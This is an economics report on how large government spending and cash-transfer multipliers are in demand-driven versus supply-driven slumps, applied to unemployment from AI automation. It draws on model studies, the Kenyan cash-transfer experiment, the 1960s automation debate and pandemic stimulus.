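Jo and Zubairy (2022), in *State dependent government spending multipliers*, explain the difference between demand-driven and supply-driven recessions through wages that do not fall. In a demand-driven recession, customers stay away and inflation drops. A café that cannot cut pay then has higher wage costs relative to the price of coffee, so it lets some baristas go. Extra public spending puts them back to work at the same wage, so the café's costs do not rise and the central bank has no reason to raise interest rates. In a supply-driven recession, prices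 rise, so a barista on the same wage costs less to employ relative to the price of coffee. Few people are involuntarily unemployed, and extra spending mostly raises wages and prices.

In their model, the multiplier starts at 1.7 in a demand-driven recession as deep as that of 2008–2009, compared with 0.54 in a supply-driven recession or a boom. It falls to 0.88 over five years as the recession fades. The initial multiplier is 0.82 if the recession is half as deep and 2.4 if it is 50% deeper. A much larger programme has a lower multiplier, 1.46, because additional spending has less effect as unemployment falls and the labour market tightens. The multiplier also depends on how people are assumed to respond to being poorer. If higher taxes lead households to want more work, it is only 0.67 in a demand-driven recession, close to the 0.53 in a supply-driven one.

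To test the idea, they split the high-unemployment quarters in the long US data by whether inflation was below or above its trend. Most of the Great Depression and the recession of 2008–2009 fall in the low-inflation group. The recessions of the mid-1970s and early 1980s begin in the high-inflation group.

| Multiplier | Low unemployment | High unemployment, low inflation | High unemployment, high inflation |
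|---|---|---|---|
| Military news, two years | 0.59 | 1.26 | 0.23 |
| Military news, four years | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Both kinds of surprise, two years | 0.42–0.43 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Both kinds of surprise, four years | 0.30–0.55 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

This partly explains why Ramey and Zubairy found the same multiplier of 0.6 with and without slack. Their slack periods include both recessions in which public spending had a large effect and recessions in which it had very little. But the gap between the two kinds of recession is much smaller after four years, and the two-year gap is no longer statistically reliable when the researchers use both kinds of surprise. The split also relies on inflation to infer what caused each recession, since nobody observes the cause directly.

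US states show a similar pattern. The relative multiplier for military spending was 3.9 where both employment and inflation were low, and about zero where employment was low and inflation was high. Both estimates have margins of error of more than two points either way. The published version, *State-Dependent Government Spending Multipliers* (Jo and Zubairy, 2025), keeps the main finding and gives more weight to how deep the recession is.

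Ghassibe and Zanetti (2022), in *State dependence of fiscal multipliers*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on wages. In their model, sellers sometimes have idle capacity and buyers sometimes cannot get what they want. When restaurants have empty tables because demand has fallen, the government can book some without displacing private customers. But if supply has shrunk and people are already queueing, each table it books leaves a private customer without one. Ghassibe and Zanetti find that spending multipliers are large in demand-driven recessions and small or possibly negative in supply-driven ones. Payroll tax cuts, which lower production costs, do little in demand-driven recessions and a lot in supply-driven ones. They test this by sorting past episodes according to whether output and inflation moved in the same direction.

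A slump caused by automation fits neither type. In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, firms could produce slightly more than before, the opposite of an oil shock, but they lack customers and people are out of work, as in a demand-driven recession. The multiplier should be large by the reasoning in Ghassibe and Zanetti's model, because extra capacity leaves more sellers short of customers. Jo and Zubairy's reasoning also suggests a large multiplier, because money wages stay above the level at which firms would employ everyone.

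The comparison fails on prices. In Jo and Zubairy's model, every worker adds the same amount of output, so firms can hire more people without raising their costs per unit. In the running example, each extra worker adds less, so prices rise by 4.6 percent on the way back to full employment. A government could then face high unemployment together with above-trend inflation. In the historical data, that combination marks an oil-shock recession, with a multiplier of 0.2 to 0.6. Officials who relied on that estimate might spend too little. They could also spend too much, because if most of the unemployment were structural, extra spending would run into shortages much as it did in the 1970s, even though new software had caused the unemployment.

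The United States was in neither position in late 2026. Unemployment was well under the 6.5 percent threshold, so the multiplier estimates for low unemployment apply, and these run from 0.3 to about 0.7.

### Evidence on cash payments

Most of these studies measure government purchases. Ramey and Zubairy exclude transfers from their data and say that their results do not show the size of the transfer multiplier. Evidence on cheques comes from smaller or more unusual cases.

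Two of the studies in Chodorow-Reich's review concern the 1930s. One examines the bonus that the US government paid to First World War veterans in 1936. States bought about three more cars for every ten additional veterans, and cities with more veterans built more homes. These results show that recipients spent the money, but they do not give a multiplier for the whole economy. The other study used differences in how strongly states' federal funds responded to national changes in spending. It estimated a multiplier of 0.96 for federal spending without transfers and 0.83 with them, which suggests that transfers had a somewhat smaller effect, although the margins of error overlap widely.

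The best experiment took place in rural Kenya. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied one-off grants of about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households, in a randomized trial covering 653 villages. The charity GiveDirectly paid out $11 million over 24 months, according to *Johannes Haushofer*, the Jain Family Institute's short account of the study. The grants came to more than 15 percent of local GDP, almost five times the share transferred in the running example.

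Recipients spent more and bought more assets. Households that received nothing also spent more, and local firms sold more. The researchers estimate that each dollar raised local output by $2.50. Prices rose by only about 0.1 percent on average, and by less than 1 percent even when the payments were largest.

A plausible reason is that many small rural businesses had spare capacity. A grain mill owner who spends part of the day waiting for customers can mill more grain without hiring anyone or buying another machine. Villages could also bring in goods from the rest of Kenya, where the grants were too small to have much effect. If a country paid everyone at once, its only outside supply would be imports.

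The multiplier of 2.5 is also regional. Donors elsewhere paid for the grants, so no villager faced a tax to fund them, and Kenya's central bank had no reason to respond to events in one rural district. The recipients were poor, but they had not just lost their jobs. Egger and colleagues disclose that one of them, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and chairs its board without pay, though random assignment leaves less room for bias than most methods. The experiment shows that a very large cash injection need not raise prices where businesses are underused, but not how underused they would be in a rich country after a wave of automation. The pandemic payments were a far larger test in rich countries, but the pandemic had also reduced supply.

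### Temporary spending and lasting job losses

Nearly all of these estimates come from spending that people expected to end. Wars end, the Recovery Act paid out most of its money in about two years, and each Kenyan household received its grant once. Ramey and Zubairy stop their calculations at five years because their method becomes less reliable after that, and they warn that they may miss the drag from later tax increases. People who expected support to last for decades would also expect decades of taxes to pay for it, and firms might add capacity to serve the extra customers. There is little historical evidence on which effect would be larger.

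A longer slump could raise the multiplier. In Jo and Zubairy's model, the multiplier falls from 1.7 to 0.88 over five years, partly because the recession ends and the unused labour disappears. If automation kept weakening demand for labour, that slack might last longer. But wages have more time to adjust in a long slump, and people who go years without work may become harder to employ.

Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Philippe Wingender studied lasting changes in public money. Many US federal payments to local governments depend on population, which officials estimate between the censuses held every ten years. When a new census shows that a county has more residents than estimated, its funding rises permanently. Using these corrections, they found that each extra dollar raised local income by $1.70 to $2, and that $100,000 created about 3.3 job-years, with a range of 0.4 to 6.2. These figures,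 which Chodorow-Reich reports, are at least as large as those for temporary spending. But taxpayers elsewhere fund the increase, and because it is permanent, residents can count on being richer for life and spend more than they would out of temporary aid. Chodorow-Reich's argument that outside money makes little difference holds only when the aid is temporary, so a country that had to tax its own residents for the same payments could not expect the same result.

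Multipliers also measure output, and the number of jobs needed to produce a given amount of output may change. Chodorow-Reich converts jobs into output using the $105,000 that the average American worker produced in 2009. At that rate, $100,000 of spending with a multiplier of 1.76 supports about 1.7 jobs for a year, at roughly $60,000 each. If automation doubled output per worker and the multiplier stayed the same, the same spending would support about 0.8 jobs, at roughly $120,000 each.

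A programme with the same effect on output would eventually return fewer people to work, but probably not at once, because firms need extra workers to raise output until they can add machines.

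## When extra spending raises prices before it restores jobs

Extra spending leads to hiring only where employers can find the workers they want. In February 2026, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook told a conference of business economists that AI could weaken the link between spending and hiring. In her scenario, higher productivity would keep output growing strongly while some people lost their jobs before new kinds of work appeared. She said a rise in unemployment then "may not indicate increased slack", and the central bank might be unable to lower unemployment without adding to inflation.

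Cook thought the transition had begun. Demand for coders had fallen and unemployment among recent graduates had risen, although the overall rate was only 4.3 percent and layoffs were few. But she also said the natural rate of interest could fall, as it does before Fornaro and Wolf's slump, if well-off consumers end up with a larger share of income. Extra spending would then put people back to work.

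She was speaking about interest rates, and suggested that education and workforce programmes might address the problem in a more targeted way. But her reasoning applies to any policy that raises spending across the whole economy. A family that gets a cheaper car loan and a family that gets a government cheque both have more to spend, and they spend much of it in the same places. If those places are already short of staff, the extra spending does little for the claims handler. Unlike a central bank, however, a government can choose what it buys.

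### Two labour markets and one interest rate

Brault and colleagues study this problem in a model with two sectors, only one of which adopts AI. That sector employs 30% of workers, and households always spend 30 cents of each dollar on its products. For about a year, workers and machines cannot move between sectors, wages can rise but not fall, and firms only partly adjust their prices.

One paper compares two kinds of AI that each increase what the AI sector can produce by about 2 percent. Augmentation makes each worker 3 percent more productive. Automation raises the share of tasks that machines do from 30 to 34 percent.

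Augmentation reduces employment because prices adjust slowly, which may also be why hours fell after earlier improvements in technology. Insurers pass on only part of their savings to customers, so sales do not grow enough to keep every claims handler employed. If prices adjusted fully, sales would grow just enough to employ everyone.

Automation eliminates more jobs because machines take over tasks directly. It also raises costs in the model, because every firm in the AI sector wants more machines at once and the supply is fixed, so the price of using them goes up. This increase would be smaller, and costs might even fall, if firms could add machines quickly.

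The interest rate starts at about 4.2 percent, which keeps everyone in the other sector employed. To restore full employment in the AI sector, the central bank has to cut the rate to 2.68 percent after augmentation and to 0.83 percent after automation. Brault and colleagues use the term "sectoral wedge" for the gap between the rates that the two sectors need for full employment, which is 1.48 percentage points for augmentation and 3.34 for automation. The table adds this report's own calculations from the paper's parameters.

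| | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| **If the interest rate stays at 4.2 percent** | | |
| Unemployment in the AI sector | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| Unemployment in the whole economy | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Change in overall prices | −0.2% | +0.2% |
| **If the central bank restores full employment** | | |
| Rate cut | 1.48 points | 3.34 points |
| Rise in total spending | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| Change in the AI sector's prices | −0.6% | +1.2% |
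| Change in the other sector's prices | +1.4% | +3.3% |
| Change in overall prices | +0.8% | +2.7% |

The rate cut is poorly targeted because 70 cents of each extra dollar goes to the sector that has nobody left to hire, where it can only raise wages and prices. The AI sector gets the other 30 cents and uses most of it to rehire.

Plotting inflation against unemployment for every possible interest rate gives a Phillips curve with three regions. In the flat region, rates are above 4.2 percent and both sectors have idle workers, so a rate cut brings back both waiters and claims handlers with almost no effect on prices. In the trade-off region, all the waiters have jobs but some claims handlers do not, so more spending raises restaurant prices while it creates jobs in insurance. Each percentage-point fall in unemployment here adds about 2 points to inflation. In the vertical region, everyone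 has work and extra spending only raises prices.

The cost is about 2 points for both kinds of AI (1.98 for augmentation and 1.95 for automation). Automation is harder to deal with because the economy starts with more unemployment and prices already rising. To keep overall prices stable after automation, the central bank would have to raise its rate above 4.2 percent and put people in both sectors out of work.

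If machines took over a little more than five extra percentage points of tasks, instead of four, the central bank would also run out of room to cut interest rates, because by this report's calculation the AI sector would need a rate below zero. The government might then send people cheques, but these would raise prices as much as the rate cut would have.

The model leaves out the loss of spending that Fornaro and Wolf study. All its workers belong to one large household that pools its income, so a dismissed handler keeps eating out. In a real town she would stop, a waiter would lose his job too, and the economy would probably start in the flat region. The trade-off would begin only after public spending had brought the waiter back to work, when the handler would still be looking for a job.

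### How stable prices can hide the problem

Governments and central banks usually judge whether they have stimulated the economy too much by looking at overall inflation. In the Canadian model, this works after automation because prices rise in both sectors. It is less reliable after augmentation because the AI sector's prices fall and lower the average, especially when more of the economy uses AI.

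If the AI sector accounted for 70 percent of the economy instead of 30 percent, overall prices would hardly change when a central bank restored full employment after augmentation. The other sector's prices would still rise by 1.4 percent, and the wedge would still be 1.48 points. Brault and colleagues describe this stability in overall prices as "cancellation, not balance".

A finance ministry that used overall inflation to set the size of its cheques could keep increasing them while care homes and building firms competed for the same few workers. A 2 percent difference between sectors is small, but the shock in the model is small too.

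### Cheques and aimed spending in the same model

Brault and colleagues do not study public spending, but in their model interest rates matter only through their effect on total spending. We infer that a cheque to every household would work just like a rate cut. The cheques would have to raise total spending by 3.3 percent to undo the job losses from automation, and overall prices would rise by 2.7 percent in the process.

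The government could instead buy services directly from the AI sector, as the city did when it commissioned a flood survey from people who can assess claims. By this report's calculation, purchases worth 1.0 percent of total spending would then restore full employment and raise overall prices by only 0.4 percent. This assumes that households' spending stays the same and that the government has a use for what it buys. In practice, the rehired handlers would eat out more, adding slightly to the pressure on restaurants.

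Sending cheques only to the handlers gets money to those who need it and costs less than paying everyone. But the handlers would still spend about 70 cents of each dollar in the sector that is short of staff, so targeting the cheques does not by itself direct spending towards idle workers.

Moving workers to other sectors helps more than redirecting money. If workers could switch sectors at no cost, the wedge would shrink from 3.34 points to 1.05 after automation, and from 1.48 to 0.44 after augmentation. Workers who left the AI sector would no longer need jobs there, and the firms they joined could meet extra demand by producing more. The paper therefore recommends retraining and subsidies for changing sectors, alongside lower interest rates.

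When capital can move freely, the AI sector draws it away from other firms after automation, those firms' costs rise, and the wedge widens to 4.09 points. The model does not include data centres, but the effect resembles the competition between data centres and homebuilders for electricians. It is also a reason to hesitate before subsidising AI investment in the hope of lowering prices quickly.

### When extra inflation is worth accepting

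None of this proves that a government should stop extra spending as soon as prices begin to rise. *Monetary Policy in Times of Structural Reallocation* (Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues, 2021), the source of the Canadian authors' framework, argues that some inflation above target can be the better choice when there is a lasting change in what people want to buy, such as a shift from city-centre cafés to home delivery.

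In the main example, half the workers are in each sector, and customers move 2 cents of every dollar they spend from the shrinking sector to the growing one. If total spending stays the same, 4 percent of the people in the shrinking sector lose their jobs, while prices in the growing sector rise by 4 percent because it cannot expand. Total spending has to rise by about 4 percent to employ everyone, which leaves prices about 8 percent higher in the growing sector and about 4 percent higher overall.

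The inflation helps by making delivery more expensive compared with café meals, so that some customers go back to the cafés. Café meals could become cheaper instead if wages and prices could fall, but café wages do not fall, so delivery prices have to rise. Guerrieri and colleagues find that the best amount of spending always exceeds the amount at which the growing sector first runs out of workers, and that it usually leaves some unemployment.

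After automation in the Canadian model, the AI sector's products have to become about 2 percent cheaper relative to the other sector's before customers will buy everything the AI sector can make at full employment. Because the AI sector's wages cannot fall, prices rise in both sectors instead, by 1.2 percent in the AI sector and 3.3 percent in the other.

Guerrieri made the same point in MNI's *Loose Fed aids labor reallocation*: "Tolerating a little higher level of inflation has some advantages." She said this in 2021, while pandemic inflation was still building, which is a fair reason for caution. In her model, an inflationary spiral cannot start because prices jump once and adjust freely afterwards. The paper mentions an older group of economists who thought a one-off change in relative prices could cause lasting inflation when wages rise automatically with prices and people expect past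 inflation to continue.

The argument also depends on how much prices rise. An increase of 2 or 3 percent in overall prices, spread over several years, is worth accepting to put everyone back to work. But if AI spread from one occupation to the next for a decade, each wave would need its own price adjustment, and households might well come to expect the increases.

### Does support delay the move to new work?

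The economy adjusts through workers changing sectors as well as through prices, and Brault and colleagues warn that strong support for demand could slow those moves. Automation permanently reduces the number of workers the AI sector needs. By this report's calculation, the sector would employ 28.8 of every 100 workers once wages, prices and jobs had fully adjusted, down from 30. A rate cut that restores all 30 jobs therefore keeps some people in jobs that will not last. After augmentation, the sector still needs 30 workers in the long run, so restoring all 30 jobs does not have this drawback.

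An older tradition in economics, the liquidationist view, goes further and treats recessions as useful because they close firms and end jobs that have no future. The reverse-liquidationist view holds that booms do more than recessions to move workers into new jobs, because new firms grow and hire when customers are plentiful.

Guerrieri and colleagues show that extra spending can either slow or speed up workers' move out of a shrinking sector. People leave because they cannot find work there or because another sector pays more. Extra spending makes it easier to find work in the old sector, which discourages them from leaving, but it also raises pay in the growing sector, which attracts them. In a version of the model where wages cannot move at all, only unemployment pushes people out, so extra spending slows the move. When wages can rise but not fall, higher pay has the stronger effect, so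 extra spending speeds up the move.

Wages in the Canadian model can rise but not fall, which weakens the paper's warning that support could delay workers' moves out of the AI sector. The paper mentions this delay as a possibility but does not simulate it. With the interest rate unchanged after automation, a worker who left the AI sector could expect to earn about 4 percent more elsewhere, counting the risk of unemployment. After the 3.34-point cut, pay in the other sector would be about 11 percent higher than in the AI sector, by this report's calculation, if nobody had moved yet. The cut therefore makes leaving more attractive. For the warning to hold, wages elsewhere would have to respond slowly, or the support would have to last long enough to persuade people that their old jobs were safe.

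Real wages seem to behave more like those in the optimistic version. Guerrieri and colleagues cite a study of job advertisements by Jonathon Hazell and Bledi Taska, which found that posted wages rise in states where unemployment falls but do not fall where it rises. They also cite work by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and Johannes Wieland, who found that shifts of employment between industries raise unemployment during recessions but appear not to during expansions. This evidence favours a strong labour market, although it comes from ordinary industrial change. Guerrieri and colleagues leave open which effect is larger in practice.

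Higher pay attracts people only into jobs they can do. It might bring a claims handler to a delivery depot within a week, but she would need years of training to become a nurse.

Even without public support, too few workers change sectors. A worker who leaves the shrinking sector reduces competition for its remaining jobs and eases the labor shortage in the sector they join, but isn't paid for either benefit. A subsidy for moving corrects this. In a numerical example from Guerrieri and colleagues, a well-chosen subsidy eliminates unemployment with much less inflation than spending alone would cause.

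### Telling slack from mismatch

A government choosing between broad spending and help with moving can look at four kinds of data.

| Evidence | Customers are missing (slack) | Workers do not fit the jobs (mismatch) |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies against unemployment | Vacancies fall as unemployment rises | Vacancies stay high as unemployment rises |
| Wage growth by sector | Slow nearly everywhere | Fast where staff are short, slow elsewhere |
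| Length of unemployment | Longer in most occupations | Longer mainly in the declining occupations |
| Prices outside the automating sectors | Little pressure | Rising pressure |

The Beveridge curve plots job vacancies against unemployment. Suppose a city has 100 people out of work and 20 vacancies. Even perfect retraining could place only 20 of them, and the other 80 would need new jobs. If the city had 90 vacancies, retraining could place up to 90.

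Few vacancies do not always mean few customers, though. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports that one IT services firm told Federal Reserve staff it had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead. If that firm won more orders, it might buy more software and still hire nobody. Vacancies may also stay open even though suitable people have applied. Lenzu points out that AI makes applying for jobs so easy that employers may receive far more applications for each post and spend longer sorting them.

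Wages are a poor guide to the depth of a slump because they rarely fall. In the Canadian model, pay in the AI sector is the same whether 1 percent or 4 percent of its workers are unemployed. Average pay can also rise because hiring has stopped. If an insurer stops taking on trainees, its average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise. Fast wage growth in nursing does not necessarily mean that the whole economy is overheating, since higher pay draws people into nursing in the model of Guerrieri and colleagues.

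The length of unemployment has attracted the most attention because it has changed. Suppose that each month 1.2 percent of people with jobs lose them and 30 percent of the unemployed find work. Unemployment then settles at about 3.8 percent. If only 25 percent find work each month, it settles at about 4.6 percent, even though people lose jobs at the same rate. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds this pattern in the United States. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among young workers, because people take longer to find jobs, not because they lose them faster.

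Slow hiring can look like mismatch, but weak demand also causes it. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, report that job finding fell more in occupations exposed to AI, and most among people with stable work histories. In a companion article, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they find that this group is too small to explain the national change. Workers less exposed to AI account for about half of the fall in job finding since mid-2023. They conclude that AI is an important cause but not the dominant one.

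The other half might come from high interest rates, which Axios suggested had hurt entry-level hiring more than AI. Some of it could also come from AI indirectly, if waiters lose work because claims handlers stop eating out. Not every change in the exposed group is recent, either. According to Business Journal Daily's *Job advantage for college grads shrinks, economic adviser says*, Kaymak's earlier research found that young graduates' time in unemployment started to change after 2000, long before chatbots could have affected it.

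Prices outside the automating sectors show most directly whether extra spending has reached its limit, but data centres have made those prices hard to interpret. Data centres raise the cost of power and building work for everyone, and the Minneapolis Fed adds that consumers made richer by the stock market are spending more. Prices could therefore rise even in a town with many unemployed claims handlers. Automation itself can also cause a one-off rise in prices, as Fornaro and Wolf showed.

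Cook tried to separate these causes in a September 2026 speech, which Irwin (2026) covered in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*. She thought that higher prices for chips, computers and software partly reflected a shift in spending that would ease as supply caught up, and that the Fed's tools were "too blunt to target narrow sectors". She worried more about rising costs in construction, labour and energy, which the whole economy uses. A government could make the same distinction before sending out cheques, but it would still have to ask why those costs were rising.

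Lenzu advises looking directly at firms' costs and pricing, because AI makes estimates of the output gap less reliable. A restaurant that raises its prices because electricity costs more may still have empty tables, and a government payment to a laid-off claims handler would help fill them. If it raises prices because it cannot find a waiter, the same payment will only make customers wait longer for a table.

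## Two precedents: the United States in the 1960s and the pandemic

In 1961, American officials had to decide whether slack or mismatch explained high unemployment, which many people blamed on automation. About 7 percent of the workforce was unemployed when John F. Kennedy became president that January, up from 3 percent when the Korean War ended and 4 percent at the height of the mid-1950s boom, according to Brookings (2016). Computers had begun to control assembly lines and do secretarial work, and by the middle of the decade the country was in what McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, calls an "automation panic". In a message reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014), Kennedy asked Congress for a four-year programme to train or retrain several hundred thousand workers because automation had made their skills obsolete.

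### The dispute over structural unemployment

Charles Killingsworth, an economist at Michigan State University, thought technology had "twisted" the demand for labour. Farm jobs were disappearing while schools, hospitals and laboratories were hiring, so employers wanted fewer poorly educated workers and more highly educated ones. As evidence, he noted that unemployment had risen among the poorly educated and fallen among the highly educated. He expected that if the government simply raised total spending, employers would run short of skilled workers and prices would rise before unemployment fell to 4 percent. He looked back on the dispute in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (Killingsworth, 1979).

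Walter Heller, who chaired Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, accepted that industries were changing but saw no sign that structural unemployment had grown since the Second World War. His council blamed unemployment on "fiscal drag". Because income tax rates rose with income, tax revenue grew faster than government spending in every recovery, which drained purchasing power before everyone was back at work. In October 1963 Heller told a Senate committee that a large tax cut would by itself bring unemployment down to 4 percent. Unemployed people would gain little from the cut directly, but the extra spending it produced would give them jobs.

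The council expected training to do little until demand recovered, though it did not oppose it. While the council was asking for a $13 billion tax cut, the main federal training programme received about $130 million. If some skills became scarce, the council expected employers to train people and workers to seek training, as the market had always prompted them to do.

A 1961 study for a congressional committee, mainly by the economist Edward Kalachek, used the experience of 1948 to 1957 to calculate how much unemployment each occupation and industry would be expected to have. Most of the groups thought vulnerable to technology had less unemployment than expected. Killingsworth objected that the study refuted a claim nobody had made, namely that structural unemployment had suddenly surged in mid-1957 while demand was adequate. He agreed that demand had been weak. The two sides disagreed about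 how far extra spending could reduce unemployment before it caused inflation.

### The tax cut and the war

The tax cut Congress passed early in 1964 was worth about 2 percent of output. The table's unemployment rates are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?* (2012), and its inflation rates are from the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-*.

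| Year | Unemployment (%) | Inflation (%) | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7 | 1.1 | Recession ends |
| 1962 | 5.5 | 1.2 | Kennedy's advisers propose a tax cut |
| 1963 | 5.7 | 1.2 | Heller testifies to the Senate |
| 1964 | 5.2 | 1.3 | Tax cut takes effect |
| 1965 | 4.5 | 1.6 | Vietnam build-up begins |
| 1966 | 3.8 | 3.0 | War spending grows; Federal Reserve tightens credit |
| 1967 | 3.8 | 2.8 | Brief slowdown; Federal Reserve eases credit |
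| 1968 | 3.6 | 4.3 | Temporary tax increase |
| 1969 | 3.5 | 5.5 | Federal Reserve tightens again |

Between 1961 and 1965 unemployment fell by 2.2 percentage points and inflation rose by only half a point. Over the next four years unemployment fell by one more point and inflation rose by almost four points. Spending put idle workers and capacity to use in the first period and mostly raised prices in the second.

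The tax cut deserves some of the credit for the first period, though the recovery was under way before Congress acted. The council estimated that output was about $30 billion below potential and originally proposed a $10 billion cut, so each dollar of the cut had to raise total spending by about $3 to close the gap. It expected households to spend their tax savings and firms to invest more as sales grew. In *The Kennedy-Johnson Tax Cut*, Prachowny (2000) severely criticizes the council, but he compared a small model of the economy with and without the cut and concluded that the cut closed the gap.

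Killingsworth thought economists gave the tax cut far too much credit. Unemployment fell by 2.1 points between early 1964, when it was 5.4 percent, and its low of 3.3 percent in 1969. He attributed 1.6 points of this to other causes:

- The draft, and the college places that many young men took up because of the war, accounted for 0.9 points.
- Larger government job programmes, whose participants officials began to count as employed in 1965, accounted for 0.5 points.
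- A further change in the definition of unemployment in 1967 accounted for 0.2 points.

Without these, Killingsworth argued, unemployment would have stayed at about 4.9 percent. But his figures are for 1969, and most of the fall happened earlier. By the end of 1965 the rate was already 4.1 percent, 1.3 points lower than before the tax cut. Even if the job programmes had already had their full effect by then, 0.8 points of the fall would be unexplained, and the war was still too small to explain much of that. His case is stronger for the late 1960s, when defence industries provided about half of all new blue-collar jobs.

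Prachowny blames the later inflation on the failure to reverse course. Output had passed its potential by 1965, but the council responded by raising its estimate of potential output growth from 3.5 percent a year to 3.75 and then 4. Over four years, the extra half point of growth adds about 2 percent to estimated potential output, roughly the size of the whole tax cut. The council also asked companies and unions to hold down prices and wages voluntarily, which did not remove the excess demand.

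Taxes were also much harder to raise than to cut. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had warned Kennedy in 1962 that "tax reduction is highly irreversible". Congress did not pass a tax increase until 1968, and the one it passed was temporary. People who expect a tax to end soon have less reason to cut back, so the increase reduced spending by less than economists had predicted. The Federal Reserve tightened credit in 1966 but eased it again in 1967, and Prachowny thinks monetary policy was too loose for the spending Congress had allowed. By 1970 inflation was 5.8 percent even though unemployment had risen to 4.9 percent.

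Prachowny also thinks, with hindsight, that the target was too low, because unemployment could not stay below 5 to 6 percent without inflation rising. That would partly vindicate Killingsworth, who had expected bottlenecks before the rate reached 4 percent. But inflation was still only 1.6 percent in 1965, so the bottlenecks came later than he predicted. He took high unemployment in the 1970s as further support, but it is hard to interpret because the oil shock also raised it.

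### What the automation commission concluded

Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964, while unemployment was still about 5 percent. Its fourteen members included the union leader Walter Reuther, the head of IBM, Thomas Watson, and Robert Solow, an economist who had worked for Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that the commission's job was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". It published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966.

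The commission blamed the high unemployment of the previous decade on slow growth in demand. It concluded that technology largely determined which people lost their jobs, while total spending determined how many were unemployed and for how long. Coal mining had lost 46 percent of its jobs in seven years, but total employment in the country did not have to fall.

The commission reasoned that if each worker produces more and more people want work, output has to grow fast enough to employ them all. A gradual fall in working hours slightly reduces the growth needed. The commission expected the labour force to grow by 1.9 percent a year until about 1970. If productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year and hours fell by 0.3 to 0.4 percent, output would have to grow by 4.3 or 4.4 percent a year to keep unemployment steady. The commission called this growth rate unprecedented in American history, but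 thought that fiscal and monetary policy could achieve it.

The commission took the effects of the tax cut as proof that most of the unemployment had been cyclical. This was reasonable evidence, but by early 1966 war spending was already adding to the tax cut's effects. The commission also reported that young, unskilled and Black workers had gained disproportionately from the recovery. Killingsworth found that the employment of less-educated men fell between 1965 and 1969. Both findings can be true, because unemployment can fall when people leave the labour force, as it did in the United States in 2026.

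The commission did not think extra spending could help everyone. It described the labour market as a queue in which employers hire the workers they most want first. A government that tried to reach the back of the queue through spending alone would put heavy upward pressure on prices. The commission therefore proposed also helping people at the back directly, with about 500,000 public jobs at an initial cost of $2 billion, or $4,000 each, more training, and a minimum income for families who could not support themselves. It thus accepted part of the structuralist case but rejected the claim that automation had caused the general rise in unemployment.

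Its forecasts assumed that the government would keep demand growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 18 million more jobs by 1975, assuming 3 percent unemployment that year. The actual rate was 8.5 percent, after an oil shock that no automation plan had anticipated.

### How far the 1960s resemble AI

Some of the early AI debate repeats the arguments of the 1960s. In both periods, economists disagreed about whether people were unemployed because demand was too weak or because they lacked the skills employers wanted, and found it hard to tell from national figures. The 1960s show that raising demand can create jobs for people during rapid technological change, even when many experts think technology has made them unemployable.

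The technology spread slowly, however. Output per hour had grown by about 3.2 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent in the previous 35 years, and faster progress in farming explained much of the difference. The commission estimated that a major discovery took about 14 years to reach commercial use and perhaps 5 more to have a large effect. By contrast, American workers were using generative AI in 4 to 6 percent of their working hours less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. Workers can use AI without losing their jobs to it, but its faster spread gives them and their employers less time to adjust.

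The cause of the weak demand was also different. In the council's account, tax revenue outgrew government spending as the economy expanded, so the government had to keep returning the surplus, for example by cutting taxes again. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the money builds up with owners, so the government would have to tax them and pay workers every year. If automation continued, the payments might have to grow.

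Heller's argument also relied on firms hiring people to meet extra orders. That was a safe assumption in 1964, when a machine that could do a clerk's work usually could not do the next task the company needed. It is less safe if firms can buy more software instead. The 1960s therefore offer good evidence that demand policy works when technology changes which jobs people do, but little about a technology that could also do most of the new jobs.

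### Replacing lost income in 2020 and 2021

The pandemic was a much faster shock, and governments responded on a much larger scale. The US economy lost 23 million jobs at the start (Leith 2023, *What caused the high inflation during the COVID-19 period?*). Congress passed three main packages: $2.2 trillion in March 2020, $900 billion that December and $1.9 trillion in March 2021. The first two cost about 15 percent of GDP in 2020, and the third about 8 percent of GDP in 2021. Bernanke and Blanchard (2023) calculate in *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* that the three together were about four and a half times as large as the 2009 stimulus, relative to the economy. The three packages would have paid for more than seven years of the transfer that closed the gap in the running example.

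Unemployment fell quickly, from 14.7 percent in April 2020 to 3.8 percent in February 2022. After the financial crisis, it was still 8.9 percent in 2011, two years after Congress passed the Recovery Act. The pandemic recovery was fast partly because of government spending and partly because many layoffs were temporary. Employers could recall these workers when restrictions ended, and the workers did not need to learn a new trade to return to their old jobs.

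Prices then rose much faster than officials expected. Consumer price inflation averaged 1.2 percent in 2020, 4.7 percent in 2021, 8.0 percent in 2022 and 4.1 percent in 2023. Prices in 2023 were about 19 percent higher than in 2019, whereas inflation of 2 percent a year would have raised them by about 8 percent. Between September 2020 and June 2021, while Congress passed two of the packages, Federal Reserve policymakers kept forecasting that inflation would return close to 2 percent by 2023.

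### How much inflation the money caused

*Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (Jordà, Liu, Nechio and Rivera-Reyes 2022) estimates the effect of government support by comparing core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, in the United States and nine other rich countries (Canada, the United Kingdom and seven in continental Europe). Before the pandemic, core inflation was about 1 percentage point higher in the United States. During 2021 it rose from below 2 percent to above 4 percent in the United States and from about 1 percent to 2.5 percent in the other countries.

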